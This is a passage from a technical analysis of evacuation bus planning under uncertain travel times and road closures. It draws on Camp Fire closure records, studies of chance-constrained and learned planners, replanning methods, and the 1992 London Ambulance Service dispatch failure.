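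Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, measured the error from assuming independent delays, using data from 16 sensors on 8.26 miles of the I-55 freeway in Chicago. Ranges that were meant to contain 90% of travel times contained only 34% to 37% under that assumption. A model in which congestion, weather and accidents affect the whole road at once produced ranges that contained 95.4%, slightly more than intended. The freeway was evidently close to the case in which every stretch always slows down together. In that case, with 16 equal stretches and normally distributed delays, a 90% range calculated as if the delays were independent would contain about 32% of trips.

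An evacuation links delays in more ways, because everyone leaves at about the same time and each closure pushes traffic onto the roads still open. When fire closed Clark Road in Paradise at 10:00, its traffic moved to Skyway, which was already slow. Maranghides and Link (2023), in slides also titled *A Case Study of the Camp Fire*, describe a bottleneck about 15 km away where 17 lanes fed into 7. The queues reached back into town.

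A bus that makes several trips also has to drive back in against the traffic. On Neal Road, police opened both lanes to people leaving, and for a time emergency vehicles heading into Paradise averaged 2 miles an hour. The worked example uses the same driving times in both directions, which would have been badly wrong there.

The 15% figure is therefore more realistic than 1.2%, but it may still be too low. Sokolov and Soyer note that real travel times are skewed, with long delays more common than a normal distribution predicts. Under a normal distribution, even with fully shared delays, the 57-minute plan takes longer than 66 minutes only one time in a thousand, yet many residents of Paradise sat in traffic for hours.

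### Chance constraints and robust plans

A chance constraint requires the probability of a late return to stay below a set level. Saeed, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026), in *N(CO)$^2$*, define it for the orienteering problem with uncertain travel times. If $D$ is the time the plan actually takes, $T$ the latest return time and $\varepsilon$ the accepted risk, the plan must satisfy

$$\Pr[D > T] \le \varepsilon .$$

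If delays are normally distributed, this is the same as requiring

$$\mu + z_\varepsilon\,\sigma \le T ,$$

where $\mu$ is the expected duration, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $z_\varepsilon$ a number that depends on the accepted risk. For a risk of 1% it is 2.33. The product $z_\varepsilon\,\sigma$ is the spare time the plan needs.

*Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) treats the choice of $\varepsilon$ as a measure of the user's aversion to risk, and notes that $\varepsilon$ cannot be zero if travel times have no upper limit, because no route would then qualify.

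A robust plan is feasible for every case in a stated set. Finding one requires no probabilities, which suits disasters for which nobody has good data, but the plan may fail in cases outside the set. Suppose the set contains every slowdown of up to 10%. S-A-B-S-C-S fails because it can take 62.7 minutes. S-B-S-C-S, which leaves out A, takes at most 59.4 minutes and passes. If the set instead allows any one drive to take twice as long as expected, S-B-S-C-S can take 69 minutes and fails, while S-C-A-S takes at most 58 and passes.

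### What a 1% risk costs

The 57-minute plan needs 3.1 minutes of spare time to keep the risk of arriving late to 1% if delays are independent, and 6.8 minutes if they are shared. It has only 3 minutes, so it exceeds that risk in both cases, and the bus must use a shorter plan. The last column of the table gives the largest uniform slowdown at which the bus is still on time.

| Plan | People | Expected minutes | Risk, independent delays | Risk, shared delays | Slowdown it can absorb |
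|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-A-B-S-C-S | 15 | 57 | 1.2% | 15% | 5% |
| S-B-S-C-S | 11 | 54 | under 0.001% | 1.5% | 11% |
| S-C-A-S | 10 | 40 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 50% |

If delays are independent, the best plan within the 1% limit is S-B-S-C-S. It leaves 9 of the 20 people behind instead of 5. If delays are shared, that plan is also too risky, and the bus has to use S-C-A-S, which leaves 10 behind. The greedy rule found this same plan, which looked poor when every driving time was certain.

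Passenger numbers and spare time trade off in jumps. In the independent case, the 57-minute plan misses the 1% risk limit by about five seconds, and gaining those seconds means taking four fewer passengers. An authority that accepted a 2% risk could take all of them. In the shared case, going from 11 passengers to 10 raises the slowdown the plan can absorb from 11% to 50%. An authority should therefore compare several plans and their risks before setting a limit.

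With more pickup points the jumps are smaller, because the planner can drop one small group at a time. In Lischka and Kulcsár's tests with 100 points and one 50-seat bus, the planner's average quota was 31% with 30 minutes, 54% with 60 and 71% with 90. Each extra minute raised the quota by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. With shared delays and a 60-minute limit, keeping the risk to 1% means planning to finish by minute 53.6. Giving up those 6.4 minutes would lower the quota by roughly 4 to 5 points, or 11 to 15 of about 300 people.

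Whether delays are independent or shared matters more for plans with many short drives. A 90-minute plan with 20 equal drives needs 2.4 spare minutes for a 1% risk if delays are independent and 10.7 if they are shared.

### Building the risk limit into a planner

Saeed and colleagues make the return-trip test probabilistic. Their planner, designed for tasks such as sending a robot with limited energy to take soil samples, keeps a list of simulated values for the time left. To test a stop, it repeatedly simulates the drive there and on to the end point, and counts how often the total exceeds the time left. If the share of overruns is above the limit, the planner blocks the stop and tries another. Saeed and colleagues report that the planner's routes are about as good as an exact solver's and that it finds them faster.

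Such a planner could underestimate the risk of an evacuation plan because it draws each drive's time separately, so it assumes that delays are independent. With a 2% risk limit, it would accept the 57-minute plan because it estimates the risk at 1.2%, but the risk is 15% if the whole town slows down together. A programmer could correct this by drawing one slowdown for each simulated day and applying it to every drive.

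The number of simulations also matters. With a 1% limit on late returns and 1,000 simulations, the 57-minute plan would still pass about one test in three if delays were independent, because the simulated share varies by chance.

Like other penalties, the penalty in this planner's training reward does not enforce the risk limit by itself. Saeed and colleagues multiply the reward by one minus the excess risk. With shared delays and a 1% limit, the 57-minute plan has an excess risk of about 14% and scores 15 × 0.86 = 12.9, compared with 10 for S-C-A-S. Saeed and colleagues rely on the simulated test to exclude such routes.

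### Why harder optimization makes plans more fragile

Unused minutes add nothing to the number of passengers, so a planner that maximizes passengers tends to use them up. The greedy rule's plan has 20 spare minutes by accident, and the best plan has 3. In Lischka and Kulcsár's test with varying travel times, the more thoroughly optimized fixed plans broke the time limit in 15 of 100 cases and the others in 9. They suspect the difference arises because optimization uses up spare time.

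Errors in the estimates make the problem worse, because a search tends to pick plans whose driving times are underestimated. Dev and colleagues' program similarly picked travel plans that happened to do well on its sample of prices. If 20 plans all really take 62 minutes, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, there is a 97% chance that at least one plan looks feasible.

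An authority can protect the spare time by giving the planner an earlier limit. If the mask uses 53 minutes instead of 60, the planner cannot use up the last seven minutes as it optimizes. The plan checker should then apply the earlier limit too.

### How roads closed in the Camp Fire

A closure can add far more time than ordinary traffic. Maranghides and colleagues recorded conditions at 114 intersections and road segments in Paradise and the nearby foothills. Fire closed 28 of them, about a quarter, at least once. The table shows how many of the four main roads south out of town were fully open in each of the 25 quarter-hours from 08:00 to 14:15.

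| Southern roads fully open | Quarter-hours | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24% |
| 3 | 2 | 8% |
| 2 | 11 | 44% |
| 1 | 6 | 24% |

After 09:45, at least one of the four roads was always closed. A road counts as closed here if any of its intersections was blocked, so drivers could sometimes still use part of it. But even the open roads were often jammed.

According to NIST's *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, a guide to fires where towns meet wild land, traffic was flowing throughout Paradise at 08:00, but by 08:30 fire had overtaken vehicles on two main roads. Upper Skyway closed at about 09:00, only ten minutes after the fire's incident commander requested evacuation orders for that part of town.

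The road closures clustered in time, as delays do. Fire reached Pearson Road at 09:00, Bille Road at 09:15 and Wagstaff Road at 09:25, cutting all three main east-west roads within 25 minutes. A planner that modelled closures as independent would have given this a very low probability.

Some closures lasted no more than 15 minutes, but Bille Road, Clark Road and Skyway each had closures of more than two hours. Clark Road reopened briefly and then closed again. On upper Skyway, a bulldozer had to clear the way before a convoy of buses could pass.

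These closures stopped buses on the way in and ambulances on the way out. According to the radio log, a group of transit buses was heading for a retirement community on Pentz Road at 08:44, but fire forced them to turn back and they never arrived. Shortly after 09:00, fire trapped two ambulances that had left the hospital with patients. The crews took the patients into a nearby house and waited two hours before they could return to the hospital.

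These figures show conditions that an evacuation plan may have to handle, but the Camp Fire was the deadliest in California's history, so they can't tell us how often roads close in a typical evacuation.

### Why spare time seldom absorbs a closure

The proof that the bus can always get home assumes that the road home stays open. Suppose each drive in the worked example uses its own road, and the road from C to the shelter closes at minute 45, while the bus is at C. The quickest way back is then through A, which takes 28 minutes instead of 12. The bus returns at minute 73. The plan had 3 spare minutes and would have needed 16.

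The order of the trips can matter more than the spare time. In the order S-C-S-A-B-S, the last drive is from B to the shelter. If that road closes while the bus is at B at minute 42, the detour through A takes 18 minutes instead of 15, and the bus returns at minute 60, just in time. Both orders bring 15 people to the shelter in an expected 57 minutes, but this one is safer against a closure at the end because B has a good alternative road. However, if the road from C closed during the first trip, the bus would have to give up the second trip.

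Spare minutes hardly matter where there is no alternative road. The village of Concow, which the Camp Fire reached before Paradise, had one road out, and fire blocked it. A bus with a 60-minute limit cannot wait out a two-hour closure, even if it has just left.

Spare time helps more when it lets the bus finish before the roads close. A bus that started the 57-minute plan at 08:03, when the order for the whole town went out, would have been due back at 09:00, just as upper Skyway closed. With S-C-A-S, it would have been due back at 08:43. Traffic was already heavy by then, so even the shorter plan might have run late.

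A bus that cannot reach the shelter needs somewhere to wait. During the Camp Fire, more than 1,200 people took shelter in 31 temporary refuge areas, such as car parks and road intersections. More than three-quarters of them were in areas that stayed in use for three to nine hours. *Lessons learned from community-scale use of temporary refuge areas* (Link and Maranghides, 2026) recommends including such areas in fire response plans. A bus planner could mark them on its map and require every stop to have either a second road to the shelter or a refuge within reach. The choice of refuge matters, because none of the 14 car parks used in the Camp Fire reached the highest hazard level, but all four of the natural areas did.

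## Replanning while the operation runs

Spare time covers small delays but seldom a closed road. Another defence is reactive replanning, which means computing the remaining steps again when observed conditions differ from those the plan assumed. Replanning only helps while it is still possible to finish on time, because it can't undo the driving a bus has already done.

### The replanning loop

The program collects the position of each bus, the number of people aboard, the time, and any reports of closures or traffic. It updates the driving times and removes closed roads from its map. Then it tests the rest of the plan against the hard constraints, using the same arithmetic as a plan checker. If the plan fails, the program computes a new one, the checker tests it, and a dispatcher sends it to the driver. If no new plan passes in time, the bus follows its fallback plan. For a bus on the road,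 this is usually the quickest open route home.

Suppose the bus in the worked example finishes its first trip at minute 37 instead of 33. The trip to C and back takes 24 minutes, so the remaining plan would end at minute 61 and fail the test. A trip to D would take even longer, so the new plan is to stay at S, with 9 people safe.

A plan can also still pass the test when a better one has become available. Suppose the bus reaches B at minute 18 with 4 people aboard and finds nobody there. If it carries on as planned, it returns to S, fetches the group at C and finishes at minute 57, having brought back 10 people in total. But it now has 6 free seats, exactly enough for the group at C, so it can drive straight there and bring the same 10 people back by minute 50, with 10 minutes to spare instead of 3. The program should therefore look for a better plan after every surprise, even if the old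 plan is still feasible.

Updating the driving times matters as much as reading the clock. Suppose all drives on a given day are slower by the same percentage. The fixed plan S-A-B-S-C-S then runs late on 15% of days, as calculated earlier. A program that reads the clock at S but still assumes 24 minutes for the trip to C will send the bus whenever it is back by minute 36. This lowers the risk of running late only to 11%, because a slowdown that brings the bus back at minute 35 also makes the trip to C longer than 25 minutes. If the program applies the observed slowdown to the remaining drives, it keeps the bus at S on exactly the days when the plan would run late, and the risk falls to zero.

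If delays are independent, the delay on the first trip doesn't help predict the delay on the second. Checking the time at S then lowers the risk only from 1.2% to 1.1%, because delays on the last trip cause most of the late returns.

### Two closures, twelve minutes apart

Suppose a back road between S and C takes 20 minutes, compared with 12 on the main road. If the main road closes at minute 33, while the bus is at S, a trip to C and back would take 40 minutes and end at minute 73. The program drops C from the plan, so the bus meets its limit but brings 9 people to safety instead of 15.

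If the same road closes at minute 45, when the bus has just reached C, the bus takes the back road and returns at minute 65, five minutes late, with six people aboard. A faster computer or a better policy would make no difference, because every other route from C takes longer.

The return-trip test explains the difference, because its guarantee holds only as long as the map stays the same. Suppose the bus is at point $v$ after $\tau$ minutes, with a drive home of $t_{v0}$ minutes. If a closure adds $\Delta$ minutes to that drive, the bus can still return by the limit $T$ only if

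$$\Delta \le T - \tau - t_{v0} ,$$

that is, if the detour costs no more than the spare time on the direct way home. At C, the closure adds 8 minutes and the bus has 3. At the shelter, the time home is zero and no closure can increase it. Replanning therefore preserves feasibility only while a feasible continuation exists.

Where the road closes also matters. The bus passes a point $x$ minutes from the shelter at minute $33 + x$ on the way out and again at minute $57 - x$ on the way back, and a closure there between those times makes it late. This period lasts 20 minutes for a bridge two minutes from the shelter, but only 4 minutes for a bridge ten minutes away.

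### When to replan

Some systems replan at fixed intervals. *Online multi-modal evacuation during passenger flow outburst in urban transit system* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to crowds stranded by a transport disruption. At each time step, trained policies set how many of the taxis, buses and metro places already in service should be used for stranded passengers. Fixed intervals make it easy to coordinate several kinds of vehicle, but they delay the response to new information. If the plan is updated every ten minutes, a closure report waits five minutes on average and ten at worst.

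Event-triggered systems replan when something changes. *BiLSTM Guided LPA Planning, Re-Planning, and Backtracking* (Djemai, Kheddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for people leaving a building that compares the expected situation with the actual one after every action. If the two differ, the planner looks for the cause in the latest event and computes a new route from the person's current position. If the next step has become impossible, it directs the person back to the last place from which a permitted route exists.

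An event trigger reacts quickly to a reported closure, but it can miss small delays that add up. Suppose the program replans only when a single drive runs more than two minutes late. If each of the five drives in S-A-B-S-C-S takes one minute longer than expected, the program never replans and the bus returns at minute 62. A trigger based on the remaining spare time would catch this. Checking the spare time takes only a few additions, so a program can do it at every stop and after every report. It can then compute a new plan only when the old one fails or when an unexpected change has freed seats or time.

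The computation and the decision also take time. Darvishan and Lim measured the effect of this delay with a conventional optimization model that reroutes cars after several closures. In a small test network, the evacuation takes 22 time steps if all roads stay open. If roads close at steps 4, 6 and 8 and a new plan takes effect at step 10, it takes 35 time steps. The later the new plan took effect, the longer the evacuation lasted.

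In this network, the effect of a closure depended heavily on its location. Closing any one of five of the 22 road links did not lengthen the evacuation, because the plan did not use the link or because other roads had room for the diverted cars. Closing either of the two most critical links raised the evacuation time from 22 steps to 34.

Darvishan and Lim also modelled an evacuation of the Houston area with 56,600 vehicles. Four closures stopped 10,966 of them, and even with the new routes the evacuation took 81 hours instead of 64.5. Computing the new plan took about five and a half minutes, which hardly matters in an evacuation that lasts days but is too long for a bus with three minutes to spare.

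### Three ways to compute the remaining plan

A learned planner can rerun its policy at every stop in a fraction of a second, using the actual time and number of free seats. In Lischka and Kulcsár's planner, though, one part of the network processes the table of driving times before another part starts selecting stops. If a road closes, the program has to recompute that table and process it again, or the policy will keep choosing stops based on the old driving times.

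Once the bus is on the road, Lischka and Kulcsár's program tries only one way to complete the plan. It could instead use the latest estimates to simulate many ways to continue from the current stop, then send the bus to the first stop in the best one, but they did not test this.

Another way to replan is to solve the optimization problem again at intervals and carry out only the first part of each solution. This method, called rolling-horizon planning, often covers only a limited time ahead to reduce computation. In the bus problem, a short horizon can cause the same mistake as a mask that leaves out the return trip. At minute 33, a program that plans only 20 minutes ahead could send the bus to D, because the late return falls beyond its horizon. To prevent this, each solution must end with the bus still able to get home in time.

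*Dynamic Deployment of Mobile Charging Trucks During Natural Disaster Evacuation* (Ma, Bian and Ozbay, 2026) compares a fixed schedule, a rolling-horizon schedule and a learned policy. In its simulation of a hurricane evacuation in Hillsborough County, Florida, six trucks, each carrying three chargers, support 20 charging stations for electric cars. A truck stays at a station for two hours before moving on. The fixed schedule comes from solving an optimization model once, before the evacuation. The rolling-horizon schedule comes from solving the same model again at each decision, using the actual queues and a forecast of arrivals.

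The learned policy chooses a station for each truck without an explicit forecast of arrivals. It trained on simulated evacuations, and before each decision the program adjusts it slightly, using the 256 most similar situations from earlier simulations. If $Q_i(t)$ is the number of cars waiting at station $i$ and $R_i(t)$ is a danger weight that rises as the hurricane approaches, the average risk for $N$ electric cars is

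$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t\sum_i R_i(t)\,Q_i(t) .$$

The table shows this average, where lower is better.

| Situation | No trucks | Fixed schedule | Rolling horizon | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures closer together | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Each station fails with 15% probability | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Each station fails with 30% probability | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Each station fails with 45% probability | 10.5 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
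| Some roads carry less traffic | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Closures split the road network in two | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Replanning lowered the average risk in all six situations, though sometimes only slightly. It did not always lower the risk at the worst station. With a 45% failure probability, the highest risk at any one station was 91 with the rolling-horizon schedule, 45 with the fixed schedule and 49 with no trucks. Ma and colleagues attribute the high peaks to errors in the forecast of arrivals, which were larger and more uneven in the severe scenarios. Replanning with a poor forecast can thus send help to the wrong place, even when it improves the average.

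The learned policy had the lowest average risk in every row, but its results varied a lot between runs. At the 45% failure level, the standard deviation was 1.9, almost half the average. The study measures only risk and sets no deadline that trucks must always meet, so it can't show whether replanning satisfies a hard constraint.

The remaining method updates shortest paths after a change instead of recomputing them all. Djemai and colleagues use Lifelong Planning A*, a version of the common route-finding method A* that keeps the results of the last search and repairs only the part that a change affects. When routing a bus, searching outward from the shelter helps because the stored times stay useful as the bus moves.

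Let $g(v)$ be the stored time home from place $v$. The program compares it with the value that the neighbouring places imply,

$$r(v) = \min_{u}\,\big(t_{vu} + g(u)\big) ,$$

where $u$ runs over all places that an open road connects directly to $v$. Before the closure, the stored times are 10 minutes for A, 15 for B, 12 for C and 20 for D. When the main road between S and C closes, the options from C are the back road at 20 minutes, the way through A at 28, through B at 35 and through D at 42. The new value for C is therefore 20, which no longer matches the stored 12. The program corrects it and then checks the neighbours of C. None of them has its quickest way home through C, so the search ends after one correction.

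This method finds the quickest route from one place to another but doesn't decide which groups to fetch. A bus planner can use it to keep driving times current, then run the policy or a solver to choose the stops.

### A reacting planner against fixed plans

The test in which Lischka and Kulcsár's fixed plans ran late also included a reacting planner, which received the actual driving times and passenger numbers only as the bus drove. Each of the 100 problems had 100 pickup points, one 50-seat bus and a one-hour limit. Driving times seldom differed from the estimates by more than 10%, and nobody was waiting at 20% of the points. The more heavily optimized fixed plan was the best of 800 attempts at each problem.

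| Planner | Late returns | Missed pickup deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, heavily optimized | 15 | 4 |
| Fixed plan, less optimized | 9 | 2 |
| Reacting planner | 0 | 0 |

Excluding late returns, the reacting planner's evacuation quota was roughly between those of the two fixed plans, so it evacuated somewhat fewer people than the heavily optimized plan did on the days when that plan worked. Lischka and Kulcsár count a late return as a quota of zero, which lowers the average quota by roughly 15% for the heavily optimized plan and 9% for the other fixed plan.

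They conclude that a planner that reacts to changes, including blocked roads, can prevent violations of hard constraints such as the time limit. Their test supports a narrower claim, because no road closed while the bus was driving. In a separate test, they closed part of the city, but the program removed the affected roads and pickup points before planning the routes. If the shelter lay inside the closed area or the closure cut the network in two, they replaced the problem with a new one. With one bus and one hour, the planner brought 57% of the people to safety in that test, compared with 45% for the greedy rule. This shows that the planner can work around a known closure, which is much easier than responding when a road closes behind the bus.

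The other hard constraint, that the bus must have enough seats, was never at risk because the number of people at a point could only fall. The method also handles only one bus during an operation. It plans one bus's whole route before planning the next, which doesn't work when several buses are on the road at the same time. Lischka and Kulcsár name cooperation between buses, rising numbers of people and changing congestion as future work.

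Even for ordinary delays, the cause of the improvement is unclear. Unlike the fixed plans, the reacting planner used the actual times and had trained with a reward of zero for late returns, which encourages caution. A fixed plan can also be cautious if the planner works with an earlier limit, but the test didn't include such a plan.

A fixed plan with a limit of 59 minutes might have come close to the reacting planner. At three or four people per stop, the bus in this test makes roughly 40 to 50 short drives in an hour. If the delays are independent, a plan with that many drives needs only about one minute of spare time to keep the risk of a late return to 1%. Judging by the quotas for different time limits, giving up that minute would lower the quota by less than one percentage point.

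There is some evidence that caution contributed. The action mask uses expected times, so it allows a stop even if the bus is then expected home at exactly minute 60, with a 50% chance of being late. A policy that used every minute the mask allowed would probably have been late at least a few times in 100 problems. To separate the two effects, researchers could add to the comparison a fixed plan with an earlier limit and a policy that is trained on times without uncertainty but runs again at every stop. They would also need more problems, since zero late returns in 100 cases do not rule out a true rate of 2% or 3%.

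### Closures that the driver finds on arrival

So far, the program has received every report at once. In practice, a driver may learn that a road is closed only on reaching the barrier. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis studied this situation in 1991 as the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller has a complete map but doesn't know which roads are blocked by snow. The traveller tries to reach the destination without driving much further than someone who knew all the closures in advance.

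There is a limit to how well any rule can do. Suppose $k+1$ separate roads lead to the shelter, each takes $L$ minutes, and $k$ of them have a barrier just before the shelter. In the worst case, the driver tries all the blocked roads first. Each failure costs $L$ minutes to the barrier and $L$ minutes back, and the last road takes another $L$, for a total of

$$2kL + L = (2k+1)\,L .$$

A driver with full information would need only $L$. The closures can fall on whichever roads a fixed rule tries first, so no such rule can guarantee a factor below $2k+1$.

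A simple rule achieves this factor on any map where the traveller can turn back. After meeting a barrier, the traveller returns to the starting point and takes the shortest route not yet known to be blocked. The shortest open route is always among the choices, so no attempted route is longer than it. Each failed attempt therefore adds at most twice the length of the shortest open route, and at most $k$ attempts fail.

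Choosing the order at random reduces the expected travel time. In the example, the driver tries $k/2$ blocked roads on average before finding the open one, so the expected time is $(k+1)L$. But the deadline applies to each trip, so a bus that tries too many blocked roads first can still miss it.

For example, a bus has 30 minutes left and two roads home of 12 minutes each, one of which has a barrier at the far end. If the driver knew which road was blocked, the bus would get home with 18 minutes to spare. If the driver picks the blocked road, the bus has to drive 12 minutes to the barrier, 12 minutes back and 12 minutes on the other road, so it takes 36 minutes and arrives late. A driver who chooses at random will pick the blocked road half the time. No replanning rule can prevent this, because the driver can't tell the roads apart at the start. To guarantee arrival on time with one hidden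 closure, an authority has to allow 36 minutes for a 12-minute drive.

The return-trip test can include this allowance by replacing the normal time home with the longest time the bus could need if at most one road is closed and the driver finds out at the far end. From C, that is 12 minutes to the barrier, 12 back and 20 on the back road, or 44 in total. A bus that goes straight to C is then home by minute 56 at the latest. Under this stricter test, the bus may fetch the group at A or the group at C, but not both, and it can't go to B or D. The guaranteed plan brings home 6 people instead of 15.

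With at most one closure as before, the result changes if the driver always hears of it before leaving a stop. The bus can then use the order S-C-S-A-B-S, which gets it home by minute 60 even if the road from B closes, as shown earlier. If the road home from C closes instead, the bus takes the back road, reaches S at minute 32 and has time for one more trip, to A. The bus is never late, and on a day without closures it still brings all 15 people to S.

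Both guarantees hold only if no more than one road closes. If any number of roads can close at any time, only a bus that stays at the shelter is certain to meet its deadline.

### Reacting and forecasting

A forecast can prevent some failures that replanning would be too late to prevent. In the second closure example, the bus would have stayed at S if the program had predicted at minute 33 that the road would close. But forecasts are uncertain, and acting on them can stop trips that would have succeeded. Suppose a fire model gives a 30% chance that the road closes behind the bus, and 100 buses are in this position. A planner that uses only the current map sends them all. On average, 70 return on time with 420 people in total, and 30 return late with 180 people aboard. A planner with a 5% risk limit sends none of them and leaves all 600 people behind, although on average 70 of the trips would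 have succeeded.

In a building fire, conditions can change while a person walks down a corridor. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a planner called Safe Step that learned from simulated fires how the danger along a route develops. In use, it would take live data from sensors, adjust its advice as the fire spreads and control exit signs that can change direction. If smoke is starting to enter a hallway, for example, it can direct people away from the nearest exit before that exit becomes dangerous.

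Safe Step measures danger by the dose of toxic gas a person takes in along the whole route, and its training rewards low-dose routes. *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path. In one test case, the dose on Safe Step's route was about 62% lower. In another, Safe Step found a usable way out where the Dijkstra-based planner failed.

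The 62% can't all be credited to forecasting, because the comparison changes two things at once. According to NIST, the traditional algorithms use only current conditions and ignore the dose that builds up along the way. Comparing Safe Step with a shortest-path program that minimized the dose under current conditions would show how much the forecast adds. Safe Step so far handles only single-storey buildings and does not model how people get in each other's way. NIST describes the research as early-stage.

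Djemai and colleagues combine reaction with a milder form of prediction. Their program replans after each reported event, and a neural network trained on earlier evacuation routes estimates how much of the way remains and whether a route is likely to end in backtracking. A* uses an estimate of the remaining cost to decide which places to examine first, and it is certain to find the cheapest route only if this estimate is never too high. Djemai and colleagues therefore combine a rule-based estimate $h_o$ with the learned estimate $h_l$ as

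$$h' = \min\big(h_o,\; (1-\lambda)\,h_o + \lambda\,h_l\big) ,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the neural network. The result is never higher than $h_o$. If $h_o$ is never too high, the search still finds the cheapest route on the current map, however wrong the neural network is. The network also can't open a forbidden door or corridor, because separate rules decide which steps are allowed.

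In simulations of a university building with several floors, adding the neural network shortened the average evacuation by up to 9.6% and reduced the number of places the search examined by up to 32%. The share of successful evacuations rose to 96.2%. The smaller search is a little surprising, since a lower estimate normally makes A* examine more places. It may come from better choices between routes that look equally good, or from fewer routes that need repair later.

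The simulation gave the program every hazard report immediately and without errors. The program planned for each person separately, so crowding on the stairs had no effect. It treats a corridor as open, slower to use, or blocked, and doesn't model how smoke spreads. It predicts from patterns in past routes, whereas Safe Step was trained on how the fire itself develops.

Ma and colleagues route their charging trucks using predicted traffic. Their program takes the past hour of driving times on every road, in five-minute steps, and predicts the next hour. It chooses the route with the shortest predicted time, then after a short interval predicts again and recomputes the rest of the route. They trained the prediction model on 1,200 simulated evacuations, using a simulator adjusted to match traffic speeds recorded during Hurricane Milton in 2024.

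They compared this with a version that kept each truck on its original route. The table gives the average travel time for moves of more than an hour.

| Situation | Original route kept | Route updated |
|---|---|---|
| More households evacuate than in training | 176 min | 152 min |
| Closures split the network in two | 118 min | 105 min |
| Closures split the network in three | 111 min | 97 min |
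| Some roads carry less traffic | 143 min | 138 min |
| Departures closer together | 120 min | 119 min |

Updating the route saved 13 to 25 minutes in the three most disrupted situations, but travel times varied widely between runs. On shorter moves it saved at most about four minutes, and sometimes none, probably because they have fewer alternative routes.

These savings combine the effects of replanning and forecasting, because no version updated its routes using current traffic alone. The forecast covers only an hour, but the long moves took about an hour and a half to three hours, so the program had to plan the later part of each one without a prediction. The repeated updates may therefore account for much of the benefit.

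The study's results on choosing stations are evidence that looking ahead helps. A simple rule sent each truck to the station with the highest risk at that moment. When departures were more spread out than in training, this rule reduced the average risk by 21.5%, compared with 71.1% for the learned policy. Under the training conditions, the average risk in the last twelve hours was about the same with the rule (14.1) as with no trucks (13.3). A truck stays at its station for two hours, so a choice based only on the present queue can be wrong for most of that time.

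## Late information, drivers' choices and shared roads

Replanning during an operation depends on people and equipment outside the planner. Someone has to report road closures, vehicles have to send their location and passenger count, and drivers have to follow the new plan. If any of these steps fails, a bus can still return late even when the planner computes a new route in a second.

### How long a closure takes to reach the driver

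Five stages pass between a road closing and a driver turning. The table uses invented times, in minutes, to show how the delays add up.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A patrol, driver or sensor notices the closure | 5 min |
| Reporting | The news reaches the control room and the program's map | 2 min |
| Computing | The program finds a new plan and checks it | 1 s |
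| Approval | A dispatcher reads the plan and accepts it | 4 min |
| Delivery | The driver receives the new instruction | 1 min |

Suppose the bus in the worked example is on its way to C when the main road closes behind it at minute 36, at a point two minutes from the shelter. From C, the bus can take the 20-minute back road and return at minute 65, five minutes late. If the driver isn't told about the closure, the bus leaves C on the main road at minute 45, meets the barrier at minute 55, drives back to C and gets home at minute 85.

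If the news arrives $y$ minutes after the bus has left C, the bus has to drive those $y$ minutes back, so it returns at minute $65 + 2y$. With the delays in the table, the news arrives at minute 48 and the bus returns at minute 71. A computer twice as fast would get the bus back one second earlier. If the dispatcher approved the plan in one minute instead of four, the news would arrive just as the bus was leaving C, and the bus would return six minutes earlier.

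Computing accounts for more of the delay with a slow conventional model. If the program took five and a half minutes, as Darvishan and Lim's did for the Houston area, the bus would return at minute 82. With a learned planner, an authority gains more by shortening the other stages. For example, it could approve some changes in advance, such as sending a bus home by another open road.

Approval and delivery can take hours, and a faster route planner would not shorten that delay. After the Eaton and Palisades fires of January 2025, Los Angeles County commissioned an outside review, McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025). The review attributed delayed evacuation warnings to a lack of resources and outdated alert policies (Associated Press, *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*, 2025). It also found confusion about who had authority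 over evacuation decisions (LAist, *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings*). Thousands of people in west Altadena did not receive evacuation orders until hours after flames were first reported there (ABC7, *After-action report on LA County January wildfires finds 'series of weaknesses'*).

### The London Ambulance Service in October 1992

Wrong information can do more damage than late information. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how bad vehicle data crippled the service's dispatch system within hours.

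The system recorded emergency calls, tracked ambulances by radio and proposed the nearest available one. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. For months, control room staff had used the system alongside paper records, so they could correct its errors. At 07:00 on 26 October 1992, the service stopped using paper records, merged three divisions into one London-wide operation and began using only the vehicles the computer proposed.

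Some of the data were wrong from the start. Messages were lost in radio blackspots and on overloaded channels, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Staff could cope while there were few calls. Errors increased as calls did, and the new room layout made them harder to spot.

The program then sent several ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. This left fewer ambulances for the next call, and the program took longer to search for them because they were further away. It put calls that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list. It also produced error messages for staff to resolve by hand, and unresolved messages generated more messages. Calls scrolled off the top of the screens. At one point staff cleared the queue of error messages to speed up the system, which probably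 left more incidents without an ambulance.

The delays made the data worse. Frustrated crews may have pressed buttons out of order or taken other vehicles more often. Callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and the average time to answer the phone peaked at about ten minutes.

Demand was close to normal on both days of the failure, 26 and 27 October. Ambulances carried fewer patients than the October average, and the number of calls, adjusted for repeats, was only 6% above average. The computer worked as its designers intended on those days, but they had assumed nearly perfect information. On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to a partly manual method, which worked reasonably well until 4 November, when a programming error used up the server's memory and the computer crashed.

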